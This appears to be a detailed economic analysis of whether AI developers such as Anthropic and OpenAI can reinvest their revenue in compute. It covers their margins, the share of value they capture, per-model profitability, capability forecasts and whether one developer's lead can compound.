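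Revenue per compute dollar will be harder to sustain when the capacity Anthropic has ordered arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year, or 4.6 times its annualized compute spending in the second quarter. If these contracts supplied all its compute at today's prices, Anthropic's revenue would be about $214 billion a year at the current $2.08 per compute dollar. With a demand elasticity of two and no growth in demand, revenue would be about $100 billion, slightly less than the compute would cost. Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it.

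### The $50 million megawatt

Anthropic is often said to earn $50 million a year per megawatt, five times what OpenAI earned per megawatt in 2025. The figure comes from Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, speaking on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. The investor Tunguz quotes him as saying that revenue "has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt", while compute costs $10 million to $15 million. Patel was therefore describing a peak, and he then spoke of spending ten dollars "on inference capacity", the compute that runs models for users, to earn fifty.

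Anthropic's prospectus contains no figures in megawatts, but Patel's own cost range allows a rough check.

| Compute that the calculation includes | Revenue per compute dollar | Revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| All compute, second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 | $21–31 million |
| Paid and free use of Claude, first half of 2026 | $5.40 | $54–81 million |
| Paid use only, first half of 2026 | $6.84 | $68–103 million |

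The claim is plausible for the megawatts that serve users, especially if free users count and compute costs about $10 million per megawatt, but it is too high by roughly a factor of two for the company as a whole. OpenAI's $10.5 million per megawatt covers its entire capacity, including research, so it should be compared with Anthropic's $21 million to $31 million. Anthropic's figure is two to three times as large, and the later date and different treatment of cloud sales explain part of the gap.

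Tunguz takes the $50 million as evidence that profits from serving customers pay for training the next model. For the reinvestment loop, revenue per megawatt of the whole fleet matters more, because without the megawatts used for research, a developer would soon have no model that could earn $50 million a megawatt.

### Forecasting revenue from capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, added revenue to its model of AI progress in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the revenue method, the group fits a curve relating a leading developer's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, extends the curve, and guesses how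 much revenue a company would have when it reached that milestone.

Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, or about 17% a point. The index is rising by about 15 points a year. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow soon and assume five- to sevenfold.

Their curve can be used to check the constant-output assumption. If revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points, it doubles every 4.5 points, which is the gain that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to a doubling of effective training compute. At that rate, revenue has been almost exactly proportional to effective training compute. Under the slower assumption, doubling effective compute raises revenue by 60% to 80%.

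However, effective compute includes better algorithms, which a developer does not get simply by buying chips. If chips and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, revenue grows ninefold on the curve, with chips contributing a factor of three. The curve fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI, whose revenue only tripled each year from 2023 to 2025 even though its algorithms also improved. Any two quantities that grow exponentially will also fit a relation of this kind, whether or not one causes the other.

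Lifland and colleagues note that their method ignores the share of compute that serves customers and the margin on it, and that revenue may not be exponential in the index even if both stay fixed. They try to allow for this when they choose the parameters, and they give more weight to a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. A third method uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, but this is mild reassurance at best because the same three people guessed the inputs. Those forecasters' own medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

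#### The November update

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now consider it likely that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive during 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would prefer its automated researchers to the best human team working without AI. The group puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

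Their main reason is a report of 5 November by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

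In the demand model, faster research raises d, the growth of demand at a given price, so compute a developer already owns becomes more valuable. This could sustain the loop even if demand were not very elastic. But Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests and that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

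Test scores may also be becoming a poorer guide to useful work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that the models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of ordinary work, which automatically marked tests leave out.

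Revenue is a useful check on this dispute because customers pay for results on their own tasks, but none of the simple extrapolations in the November update uses it. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the quarter just before METR's report, which seems to conflict with research at double speed. They may both be true, since sales follow research with a delay and METR studied models and methods that customers may not yet have.

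### Whether returns to intelligence saturate

Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu raise a more general doubt in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into intelligence work, which AI can take over, and physical work. They argue that physical work is the bottleneck, so each addition to intelligence is worth less than the last. For example, better building plans help little when builders are scarce.

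A small example illustrates how the mechanism would affect reinvestment. Intelligence and physical work start with equal shares of output, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Physical work stays fixed while intelligence grows, and each earns its marginal value.

| Intelligence | Total output | Payment to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
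| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.32 |

While intelligence is scarce, doubling it brings its suppliers more income. From the middle row onwards, doubling it still raises output, at first by a third, but its suppliers earn 11% less. The reinvestment loop would therefore run out of money well before AI stopped being useful. Robots, and machinery that makes manual workers more productive, would relax the limit imposed by fixed physical work, so the argument is stronger for software running in data centres than for automation in general.

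The companies' records cannot yet be used to test this, because their revenue is too small. You and Bye estimate that all generative AI brings in close to $200 billion a year, in a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Saturation is more likely to appear first in a single use. They think revenue growth from coding agents could slow within months, much as OpenAI's growth after the launch of ChatGPT slowed from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024. New capabilities could then open another market, or existing ones could spread to more firms for a few years. These two paths would look similar in the revenue figures until the existing capabilities stopped spreading.

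Revenue cannot keep pace with compute at recent growth rates for very long. You and Bye calculate that if the two companies kept tripling their combined revenue every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They do not present this calculation as a forecast. Within that time, either growth in demand has to slow or the economy has to become much larger.

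## Company records on how much of AI's value can be reinvested

Developers receive only part of the value that AI creates, and they spend much of that revenue on running costs before they can pay for more compute. Three factors therefore determine how much of the value that AI creates goes back into the loop:

share of value reinvested = capture share × margin × share of the margin spent on new compute

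Suppose AI does work worth $100 to its users and the developer charges $10 for it, a capture share of 10%. If the developer spends $5 of that on running the models and the business, its margin is 50%. If it spends the other $5 on new compute, it reinvests 5% of the value created.

When *a* in the formula s·a − δ measures the full value of AI's work, this product replaces s. The table shows how much value each dollar of compute must then create in a year. It assumes a developer that owns its chips, has a 50% margin before hardware costs, reinvests all of that margin and loses 25% of its compute to depreciation.

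| Capture share | Share of value reinvested | Value needed to keep the stock constant | Value needed to grow by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | $25 | $75 |
| 10% | 5% | $5 | $15 |
| 30% | 15% | $1.67 | $5 |

A developer that rents its chips reinvests by renting more compute than its current customers need, mainly for research.

### What limits the price

A customer's best alternative limits what a developer can charge. If a developer's agent saves a firm $100, and a competing developer's agent would save it $90 and costs $5, the firm will pay at most $15 for the first agent.

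Anyone can download open-weight models and run them for little more than the cost of the compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. A developer can therefore charge a large premium only for abilities that are at most a few months old. Anthropic's sales are consistent with this. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports from the prospectus that model versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That figure somewhat overstates how much Anthropic depends on new models, since many customers who switched to a new version would have kept paying for the old one.

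Competition also lowers prices directly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. Price cuts can still raise revenue when demand is elastic. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the same quarter.

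Switching costs would let developers charge more, but they seem low. According to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time, and five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. So far, customers have stayed and bought more. OnlyCFO puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at 900%, which means existing customers spend nine times what they spent a year earlier. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) points out that customers could find it harder to leave models that keep learning from their work.

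A developer's revenue also depends on the unit of sale. Many businesses pay by the token, so their bill depends on how much text a model processes, not on what the result is worth. Suppose a task worth $50 takes $2 of tokens. If a new model needs half as many tokens at the same price per token, the developer's revenue from the task falls to $1. A seller that charged $5 for each completed task would keep the saving, at least until a rival undercut it. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced a price of $0.99 for each query its AI agent resolved. Such sellers often rent their models from a developer and pay by the token, in which case the seller gets the gain from pricing by result.

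OpenAI spent roughly $4 billion serving free users in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising could bring OpenAI $2 billion to $15 billion a year without growth in users.

### How much users keep

The best-known estimate, from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), is that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations in the US non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits and prices, because gains that innovators keep raise profits, while gains they don't keep lower prices relative to costs elsewhere. He found that innovators initially captured about 7% of the gains and that competition eroded their extra profit by roughly 20% a year.

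A simple formula connects these numbers. If an innovation's benefits last for ever and people discount the future at rate r, the innovator's share of the total is

initial capture × r/(r + rate of erosion)

With r at 9%, an initial capture of 7% that erodes at a rate of 20% a year comes to 2.2% of the total value. AI developers may lose their advantage much faster. If an advantage lasts four months on average, the rate of erosion is 300% a year, and a developer that initially captured half the value would keep only 1.5% of the total. But a developer that releases better models every few months keeps renewing its advantage, so its share of any one year's value can be much higher.

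There are two reasons not to use 2% as the capture share for AI. First, Nordhaus measured profit above a normal return, so his figure is closer to capture share times margin, which is 5% in the opening example. Second, he left out the ordinary return on capital, which is central to the reinvestment loop. A firm that imitates a rival's business method pays the rival nothing, but a firm that runs a copied AI model still has to pay for compute, so competition could eliminate developers' profits while chip owners still earned enough to expand.

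Direct estimates of users' gains from AI cover mostly consumers. For *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, or $97 billion a year across about 82 million users. OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2024, the year of the estimate, was $3.7 billion, according to accounts that Zitron obtained and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). That is less than 4% of the estimated gain to American consumers. Including other developers' sales would raise this percentage, and including the gains of foreign and business users would lower it.

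Such surveys measure the value of having any AI at all. A user who lost ChatGPT could switch to Claude or Gemini, so OpenAI could never charge anything close to $98 a month. Americans who use AI are also not representative of users worldwide. OpenAI's 2025 revenue, including what businesses paid, was about $15 for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. That would be a tenth of the value created if the average user valued the service at only $12 a month.

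Business customers may keep a much smaller share of the value. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, doubts that most companies have seen enough extra revenue or savings to match their growing AI bills. A firm that pays $1 million for agents and gains $800,000 is paying the developer 125% of the value it gets. It will do so only while it is experimenting or expects better results later. No one has measured the share of value that developers capture across the whole industry, and it probably differs greatly between a free chatbot and a coding agent.

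### Where a customer's dollar goes

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's expenses were $1.04 for every dollar of revenue, including 55 cents for compute. The table divides the 55 cents using the costs per gigawatt from the engineering estimates. Anthropic does not publish its rent per gigawatt, so the calculation uses OpenAI's 2025 average of $13 billion a year.

| Use of the money | Cents per dollar of revenue |
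|---|---|
| Staff, partner fees, marketing and other costs without compute | 49 |
| Chips, servers and networks | 21 |
| Data-centre buildings and power equipment | 11 |
| Electricity and other running costs | 4 |
| Extra profit for the owner of the data centre | 19 |
| Total | 104 |

The rows for equipment and buildings already include an ordinary return for investors. The 19 cents are in addition to that return and are the least certain number in the table. At the 2026 spot price for chips, data-centre owners would keep 36 of the 55 cents as extra profit.

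Nvidia's operating profit was 62% of revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to its annual report. If all 21 cents spent on chips, servers and networks went to companies with that margin, 13 cents would be profit. Anthropic also uses chips that Amazon and Google developed, and on those chips the cloud company keeps part of this profit.

These companies reinvest very different shares of what they earn. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least 36 cents of each dollar on compute for training, research and internal use. Large cloud companies spend about as much on new equipment as their operations bring in, and Epoch AI projects that their capital spending will rise from $770 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027. Nvidia, which does not own the factories that would have to expand to produce more chips, spent $3.2 billion on its own buildings and equipment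 in fiscal 2025 and returned about $34 billion to its shareholders.

Some suppliers send their profits back to the developers. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares if its stock-market listing went ahead, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*. That would pay for about eight months of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate. This money comes from outside Anthropic, but it is new to the AI sector only to the extent that the buyers earned it outside AI, as Google does from advertising.

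High rents and chip prices leave a developer less to spend, but data centre owners may put the same money into new capacity. A developer with a thin margin can therefore belong to a sector that reinvests heavily.

### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. OpenAI does not publish accounts for individual models, so they counted all its products. They revised the study in March 2026, raising the estimated cost of running the models and removing free users' compute from marketing costs.

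| Item | Revised estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Compute for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. For GPT-5 it was about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. After staff and other operating costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, with a central estimate of a loss of 5% of revenue. OpenAI also reportedly owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would have resulted in a clear loss.

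Gross profit excludes research spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, and made about $2 billion of gross profit in the four months after. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

Accounts that became public later make the result look worse. Sevilla and colleagues had estimated OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending at $15 billion, but the accounts Zitron obtained show $19.2 billion. If the difference was spread evenly over the year, OpenAI spent $6.4 billion in the four months before GPT-5.

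The same accounts imply a higher gross margin for the year, 43%, probably because OpenAI classifies its costs differently. Serving paying users cost around $4.5 billion in 2025, and a 20% payment to Microsoft would add $2.6 billion. The total, about $7.1 billion, is close to the $7.5 billion OpenAI recorded as cost of revenue. This suggests that OpenAI recorded most of the compute for free users under another heading, such as sales and marketing, which came to $5.7 billion.

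### The latest accounts

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic vary in reliability. Zitron's 2025 figures for OpenAI come from leaked audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified them independently. OpenAI's 2026 results come from newspaper reports that cite documents and people. Anthropic published its 2026 figures in its prospectus. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of part-year results.

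| Company and period | Revenue | Gross margin | Compute for research | Operating result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 43% | $10.6 billion | −$20.9 billion | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | – | – | −$10.9 billion, adjusted | Told to investors, leaked |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | 40% | $4.1 billion | −$5.2 billion, before depreciation | Company projection, leaked |
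| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 85% | At least $5.9 billion | −$0.7 billion | Stated by the company* |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | – | – | −$0.6 billion | Stated by the company |

*Tom's Hardware estimated the research compute and calculated the margin from the company's figures.

OpenAI's research figure is the amount it paid Microsoft for research and development, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training. Epoch AI's data on company spending uses the Anthropic projection for 2025. The projected revenue was close to the $4.6 billion later reported in the prospectus.

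Net losses are far larger, but they are a poor measure of how much a company can reinvest. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. But $94 billion of that loss came mainly from the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, and Anthropic did not pay that money to anyone. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

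The accounts allow estimates of two of the three factors for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, the company had 66 cents of each dollar of revenue left after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. It spent at least 36 cents, or 55% of that margin, on compute for research and internal use. If its capture share were 10%, it would have reinvested at least 3.6% of the value it created. OpenAI's reinvested share of margin in 2025 was well above 100%, because its research compute cost almost twice its gross profit and investors paid the difference.

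OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 109% in the third. In dollars, the loss still grew by $0.8 billion, because costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

Anthropic's operating profit, by contrast, fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third, adjusted for share-based pay and charitable donations. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic attributes the decline mainly to $5 billion of compute that it bought on short-term contracts at much higher prices. Strong demand can thus reduce a developer's margin if the developer has to rent extra chips at short notice, and the money goes to whoever owns spare capacity.

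Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. The company's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Without further growth, it could not meet these payments from its margin and would have to draw on the $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments, most of which came from investors.

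### Does each model pay for itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that an AI company can lose more money every year even if each of its models is profitable. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* reproduces his example, in which a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The company also spends $1 billion in 2024 on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and $10 billion in 2025 on a third. The first two models each earn twice what they cost to train, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

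The example leaves out the cost of running the models. With revenue at twice the training cost, a model makes a profit only if its margin after serving customers is above 50%. At GPT-5's 30% margin, $2 billion of revenue would leave $600 million to cover a $1 billion training bill. At the 66% of revenue that Anthropic kept after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, the same revenue would leave about $1.3 billion.

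By this test, GPT-5 did not pay for itself, since its gross profit covered about 40% of the estimated research cost, but Anthropic's 2026 models probably paid for themselves. OnlyCFO's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of the year. Model versions released from April to September brought in more than $13.6 billion in sales in the third quarter. At a 66% margin, that left about $9 billion, nearly enough to cover the six months of research. At a 50% margin, which might better reflect the expensive short-term compute, earning back the cost would take a little over four months.

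Assigning research spending to individual models is partly arbitrary, because work on GPT-5 will have helped its successors and failed experiments belong to no single model. Comparing a company's total gross profit with its total research spending avoids this problem and gives a similar contrast. In 2025, OpenAI made $5.6 billion in gross profit and spent $19.2 billion on research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made $13.9 billion in gross profit, well above its research spending.

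A model can earn back its training cost without earning enough to train the next one. In Amodei's example, one model earns $2 billion, which covers a fifth of its successor's $10 billion cost, and investors have to supply the rest. Without investors, training budgets could at most double from one model to the next, even if running the models cost nothing.

Like chips, models need replacing. If over 80% of revenue depends on versions less than six months old, a large part of research spending only maintains existing revenue. OnlyCFO illustrates this by counting half of Anthropic's research and development as a cost of serving customers, which lowers the gross margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55%. The fraction is arbitrary, but some deduction like this is needed to work out how much of the margin is available for growth.

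Amodei expects the pattern to end in one of two ways. Models may become too large to expand further, after which training costs level off and the company becomes very profitable. Or models may stop improving, and the company writes off its last big investment. Dubach objects that open-weight competitors could take away the profits in either case. If they are still four months behind when the leader stops improving, they would catch up four months later. A plateau would then lower prices for users without producing the large profits Amodei expects, unless rivals also found the last generation too expensive to match.

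### When users do the saving

Value that a developer doesn't capture stays in the economy. In the opening example, the developer reinvests $5 of every $100 of value, and users keep $90. If users saved at the average national rate of 23%, they would save about $21 of that $90. If a quarter of those savings went into compute, users would contribute slightly more than the developer does.

Only some of the $90 is money. A person who would want $98 to give up a chatbot for a month does not have an extra $98 to invest. Firms are more likely to turn their gains into income, as profit or as lower prices that leave customers with more to spend or save. The economy's loop therefore depends more on AI's value to businesses than on the large surpluses consumers report.

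Users' savings also won't necessarily fund compute. People buy a company's shares or bonds when they expect a return, and a developer that captures very little of the value its models create may not offer one, however large that value is. Savings could go into housing or other businesses instead.

Firms can avoid this problem by running open-weight models on chips they own or rent. A manufacturer that buys a server to automate its own office work keeps the whole gain, so its capture share is 100% even though the model's developer receives nothing. It will keep buying servers as long as the next one saves more than it costs. Cloud companies can do the same for smaller firms and earn rent from the chips. So reinvestment in hardware can continue even if developers make almost no profit.

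Research is harder to finance when models are free, because the firms using them have little reason to pay for their successors. If no one else pays, compute can keep expanding but models improve more slowly, which removes much of the effect that could make growth accelerate. Companies with other sources of income can fund some of this research. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, and some of their income comes indirectly, through cloud services and advertising.

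## Evidence on whether reinvestment widens one developer's lead

Every AI developer can reinvest, so reinvestment does not by itself increase the leading developer's proportional lead. Suppose one developer has 2 gigawatts of compute, its rival has 1, and both double their capacity every two years. After six years they have 16 and 8. The gap has grown from 1 gigawatt to 8, but the ratio is still 2:1.

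The ratio changes only if the growth rates differ. If the leader's continuously compounded growth rate is higher by d, the ratio after t years is

starting ratio × e^(d·t)

If the leader's compute grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the rival's (d = 20 points), the ratio of their compute doubles in 3.5 years. If both developers lose the same share of their compute to depreciation, the difference must come from s·a, the reinvested revenue per dollar of compute. Suppose the rival earns $1.50 a year on each dollar of compute and reinvests half. To grow 20 points faster, the leader has to earn $1.90 at the same reinvestment rate or reinvest 63% of the same revenue. It can reinvest that larger share without investors' money only if its margin is high enough.

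Being larger can even be a disadvantage for the leader. The table starts from a 2:1 lead and uses the growth figures from the demand example, in which a developer with one unit of compute earns $1.50 per dollar.

| Situation | Ratio after five years |
|---|---|
| Both earn the same per dollar of compute | 2:1 |
| The leader grows 20 points faster | 5.4:1 |
| Each has its own market with a demand elasticity of 2 | 1.2:1 |

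If the two developers sell in separate markets, the larger one has already had to cut its price to sell more, so it initially earns only $1.06 per dollar of compute and grows more slowly. If they sell the same product in one market, extra capacity lowers the price for both, and the ratio between them stays at 2:1. A larger start helps by itself only if returns increase with size, for example because a developer with more chips can train a better model as well as run more copies of it.

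### Advantages that could compound

Better models can raise revenue per chip, as Anthropic's coding agents did in the year to mid-2026, and this lets a developer pay more for chips. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the first company to automate AI research might buy up most of the world's AI compute, because its demonstrations might attract more investment or its algorithms might make better use of each chip. But outbidding rivals is expensive, as Anthropic found when it rented extra compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026.

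AI-assisted research could widen a lead without more chips. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a leader with that speed-up would gain about 10 points a year on rivals that had no help from AI. Rivals also use AI in their research and can buy access to the leader's released models, so the leader's real advantage is the difference between its speed-up and theirs.

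A leader can protect this advantage by keeping its best models for its own use. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expects the leading developer to delay releases in 2027 because its models will be so useful for research. In the forecast, the share of its compute that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027, while the share for experiments, AI researchers and synthetic training data rises from 25% to 63%. Revenue still triples in 2027, so each chip serving customers has to earn about twice as much as in 2026.

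A developer that delays releasing its models loses revenue, because customers pay mostly for the newest versions. If Anthropic had kept each new model to itself for six months, it would have been selling models that open-weight competitors had largely matched, and would have had less money for compute. A developer could afford this for long only if investors replaced the lost revenue or its private research advantage soon produced something much more valuable to sell.

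### How rivals catch up

Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Forethought points out that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with the compute used per answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Competitors can also train their models on the output of any model a developer sells.

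Open-weight models limit how long a lead stays valuable. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the leading models by four months on average, or 8 points on its index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores on the index usually take about six months to rise that much, so the lag may be somewhat longer than the four-month average suggests. It would be longer still if open-weight developers tune their models to the tests more than others do, since Epoch AI acknowledges that such tuning can make the index overestimate some models.

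A developer that is behind can also spend more than it earns. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, a reinvestment rate of about 200%. OpenAI, now behind in revenue, is also spending far more than it earns.

Outside investors may also favour the leader, since they like to back winners, but they can stop funding a company that disappoints. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* estimates that OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom imply spending of roughly $1.3 trillion within a decade. Some of this money presumably has to come from revenue or from debt raised against it, so OpenAI would probably have to scale back its data centres if it missed its targets.

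Shared suppliers limit a leader's advantage in hardware. Nvidia sells each new generation of chips to competing developers, and Google supplies chips to Anthropic while competing with it. A supplier can also raise its prices as a leader gets richer, which turns part of the leader's advantage into the supplier's profit. Customers can use several developers' models or switch between them, so a developer that wins sales with a better model can easily lose them to a competitor.

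Competition law offers weaker protection. Regulators can block a merger or an exclusive supply contract, but US law generally allows a company to become dominant by selling a better product. Forethought expects a company with a monopoly on frontier AI to fight antitrust cases in court and lobby the government while it extends its lead. If that lead depended on only a few months of faster growth, a court case could easily come too late.

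### The record since 2023

OpenAI started with a large revenue lead and lost it. The run rates below come from You and Bye. OpenAI's first two figures are the combined total minus Anthropic's revenue.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | 5.5:1 for OpenAI |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | 2.3:1 for OpenAI |
| Summer of 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion | 1.6:1 for Anthropic |

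Over these 19 months, Anthropic's continuous growth rate was about 140 percentage points a year higher than OpenAI's. At a 20-point difference, the same reversal would have taken 11 years.

Anthropic's figures include the cloud platforms' share of sales and OpenAI's do not, but this difference is too small to explain the reversal. Cloud partners would have to receive 38% of Anthropic's revenue to make the two companies' summer figures equal, and partner fees and marketing together came to only about half that percentage in the first half of the year. Counting OpenAI's cloud sales at full price would narrow the gap further, so Anthropic's true lead in sales is smaller than 1.6:1 and hard to measure.

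Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though OpenAI was growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI expected its revenue to reach $13 billion that year and then grow 2.3-fold in 2026, twofold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, to about $100 billion. Epoch AI found no US company in the past fifty years whose revenue had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion so quickly. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. OpenAI's run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, which was faster than it had planned.

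OpenAI probably also had more compute. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that Anthropic used about 5% of the world's AI compute and OpenAI used 10–15%. Despite this, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI within about seven months because it earned more per chip. Investors had paid for much of Anthropic's early compute.

Anthropic's lead has not clearly kept growing. In the third quarter, Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue both grew by almost half, so Anthropic's stayed at about 1.7 times OpenAI's. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but they look more like equal growth than a compounding lead.

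A burst of growth can also end abruptly. Epoch AI found only three US companies that had more than doubled their annual revenue in a year after starting above $10 billion, excluding growth through mergers. Nvidia did it twice. Gilead Sciences did it in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy did it in 2022, when natural gas prices spiked. Gilead's and Cheniere's revenue then levelled off and fell over the next two years.

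#### The lead in capability

The lead in model quality has changed even more often. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

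Those figures include cases in which a developer replaced its own best model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, shows that the lead has passed from one developer to another 12 times since March 2023, or about once every three and a half months. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and took second place on a separate index by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models.

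Frequent changes in the lead show that several developers are close together, but not how much a small lead is worth. The economist DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that AI is not a winner-take-all market if the top model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%. Percentages are a poor guide because the ECI has no natural zero. At a score of 160, a 6% edge is almost 10 points, which is the gain Cunningham and colleagues estimate from two doublings of effective training compute. Customers may pay a great deal for that difference while it lasts.

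The public record also leaves out models that developers have not released. If a developer started keeping its best models to itself, its measured lead could shrink while its actual lead grew. The growth would not show up immediately in its revenue either. Faster progress in the models it released later would be better evidence.

### AI 2027's forecast of the leader's compute

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the leading developer's share of world AI compute would rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. Each year, the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold and the leader's share would grow 1.5-fold, so the leader's compute would grow 3.4-fold. Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would stay in the lead.

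| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of compute, late 2025 | 9% | 10–15% (OpenAI) |
| Leader's compute, late 2025 | 1.6 million H100 equivalents | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| World stock of AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | 11–17 million |
| Leader's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leader's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $33.2 billion by September (Anthropic) |

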